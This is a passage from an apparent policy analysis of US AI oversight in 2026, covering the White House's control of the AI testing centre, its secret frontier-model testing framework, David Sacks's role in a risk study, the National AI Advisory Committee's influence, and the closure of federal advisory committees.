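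White House involvement seems to have begun months earlier, in about April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official mentioned coordination problems.

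Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, only about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

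The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and the risk study that President Trump had commissioned from his science council, and promised continued American leadership. It did not say whether its officials could change or hold back a test result.

The critics described a risk of interference, and the new reporting line does not prove that any has occurred. But in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its research. Without published results, outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change. Kratsios also co-chairs the science council, so if the council uses the centre's results in its risk study, he will have been involved in both the evidence and the advice.

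### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The White House has also kept secret its framework for testing advanced models, which Trump ordered in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and use it to identify "covered frontier models". The government would then ask developers to give it access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them, even to selected "trusted partners".

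On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary AI safety tests were final but did not give details of the metrics or how the government would report results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large developers had read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the White House to publish it.

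The nonprofit Protect Democracy, one of the groups seeking the text, sued on 1 September to enforce a request under the Freedom of Information Act (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement over the documents, but the administration declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

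Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government refused to release 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in a letter of 30 October. One was the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications. The framework still appeared unpublished in early December.

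The White House has argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* also quotes it as saying that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Secrecy makes sense for the test questions but is much harder to justify for the rules on who takes part, how long the government has access and what happens after a bad result.

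Independent checking is possible even where secrecy is necessary. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time, but someone outside the agency could catch a mistake.

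### David Sacks's views and his role in the risk study

David Sacks, who will almost certainly lead the science council's risk study, said repeatedly in September 2026 that fears about AI were exaggerated.

Public alarm had grown after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, partly because people building AI believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trump adviser David Sacks blamed the concern on advocacy campaigns and media coverage, which he called a "fear-mongering playbook" (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*). He argued that no new regulation was necessary because developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and would be liable for any harm. He also suggested that others had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*),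 and argued that companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, and they usually know their products best. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Sacks is also right that any company can slow down by itself, but its rivals may not, so some executives want a rule that applies to all of them. His suspicions about Coxon's motives have no bearing on how dangerous the models are. For instance, the results of Britain's tests of whether a model can break into a company network don't depend on who raised the alarm.

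A strong opinion is different from a financial conflict of interest, and a committee that excluded people with strong opinions would probably have few experts. Yoshua Bengio also has strong views on AI risk, and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. But Bengio is one of 60 members, whereas the leader of a study can influence its questions, its choice of witnesses and its first draft. The council's study covers the control of models and accountability for them, so the council will have to consider whether existing law is enough, a question Sacks has already answered in public. The council could appoint a second leader who disagrees with him, and let members publish dissents.

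### What the government adopted

In its 2024 report, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) matched nine pieces of its earlier advice with actions by the Biden administration, nearly all of them in the October 2023 executive order on AI. NAIAC listed eight of these actions in a one-page summary of its achievements and wrote that the order had "operationalized" many of its recommendations.

When a government's action matches a committee's advice, the advice did not necessarily cause it. Officials may have had the same idea already or taken it from someone else. The advice is more likely to have influenced the action if it came first, the action resembles it in detail, and there is no obvious earlier source.

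The requirement for chief AI officers best meets this test. In May 2023 the committee recommended that each agency appoint a senior official to promote AI, manage its risks and ensure compliance. Five months later, the order required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer with very similar duties. The committee probably had some influence on this requirement, though its report cites no official who confirmed it.

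The committee has a weaker claim to credit for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It urged the government to carry out a plan that a separate task force had already written. The passage of the executive order that the committee quotes credits "past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force" and does not mention the committee, though the committee's support may have helped.

The committee wanted at least three agencies to try NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and report what they had learned within a year. The order instead called on a range of agencies to adopt the framework. That was broader, but the action, as the committee describes it, did not include such reports, which could have shown whether the framework worked.

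Two of the committee's other claims that the government adopted its advice are weak. The committee marked its advice on setting up the AI Safety Institute as implemented, but NIST had launched the institute a month before the committee gave that advice. The committee also matched the order's passages on civil and workers' rights to a section of its first report, but that section gave the views of only four members.

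| Measure | Committee's likely influence | After the change of administration in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Some | The Trump administration kept them |
| National AI Research Resource | Little beyond support for an existing plan | The administration backed it in its AI Action Plan |
| NIST's risk framework | Some support for wider use | NIST still offers it as voluntary guidance |
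| White House AI Council | Possible, although the committee had proposed a council for all emerging technology | Lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order |
| AI Safety Institute | None on its creation | Continues as CAISSI |

The measures that survived were useful under either president. Agencies that want to buy more AI still need someone in charge of it, and researchers need computers. The testing centre also survived, but with a budget the committee had considered far too small.

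The committee also reported that a Senate bill on AI innovation cited its work as a foundation. This is better evidence that someone used the advice, but it does not show that agencies changed what they do. The President must report to Congress on what happened to a committee's public recommendations, and these reports could provide a fuller record if officials explained in them why they accepted or rejected each recommendation.

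### The closure of more than 100 committees

By July 2026 the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to NPR (2026), or about a tenth of the total in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required more than half of the 2023 committees, which left about 430 that officials could more easily close. If all the terminated or suspended committees came from that group, they made up nearly a quarter of it.

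One of the closed committees advised the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order* reports that the committee began studying the responsible use of AI around October 2024. Its 20 volunteer members learned by email on 25 February 2025 that it had been disbanded, before its work on AI had got beyond preliminary meetings.

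The email gave the administration's reasons, which came from an executive order Trump had signed six days earlier. The order aimed to shrink the government to reduce waste, fraud, abuse and inflation, and to promote freedom and innovation. It ended several committees by name and told officials to find other "unnecessary" ones. The passage The Fulcrum quotes does not explain why this committee was unnecessary. One former member believed the committee would have hindered the administration's plans to rewrite federal purchasing rules, but offered no proof.

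There is a reasonable case for closing some committees. Congress gave most of them a two-year limit because it expected some to outlive their purpose, and even volunteers need staff and meetings. But the savings are small. Closing 100 committees that each cost as much as the National AI Advisory Committee would save about $75 million a year, or roughly 0.001% of federal spending. Former members told NPR that agencies such as NASA had become less accountable to the public. They are obviously attached to their old committees, but closing a committee does end its public meetings and minutes.

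The administration still seeks outside advice and has asked the President's science council to study AI risk. But Trump chose the council's members and can replace them. The closures suggest that he relies more on advisers close to the White House than on committees that agencies set up to hear from a range of outsiders.

A statute gives a committee only limited protection. Congress required the National AI Advisory Committee, so Trump cannot abolish it by executive order, but officials can choose not to hold its meetings.
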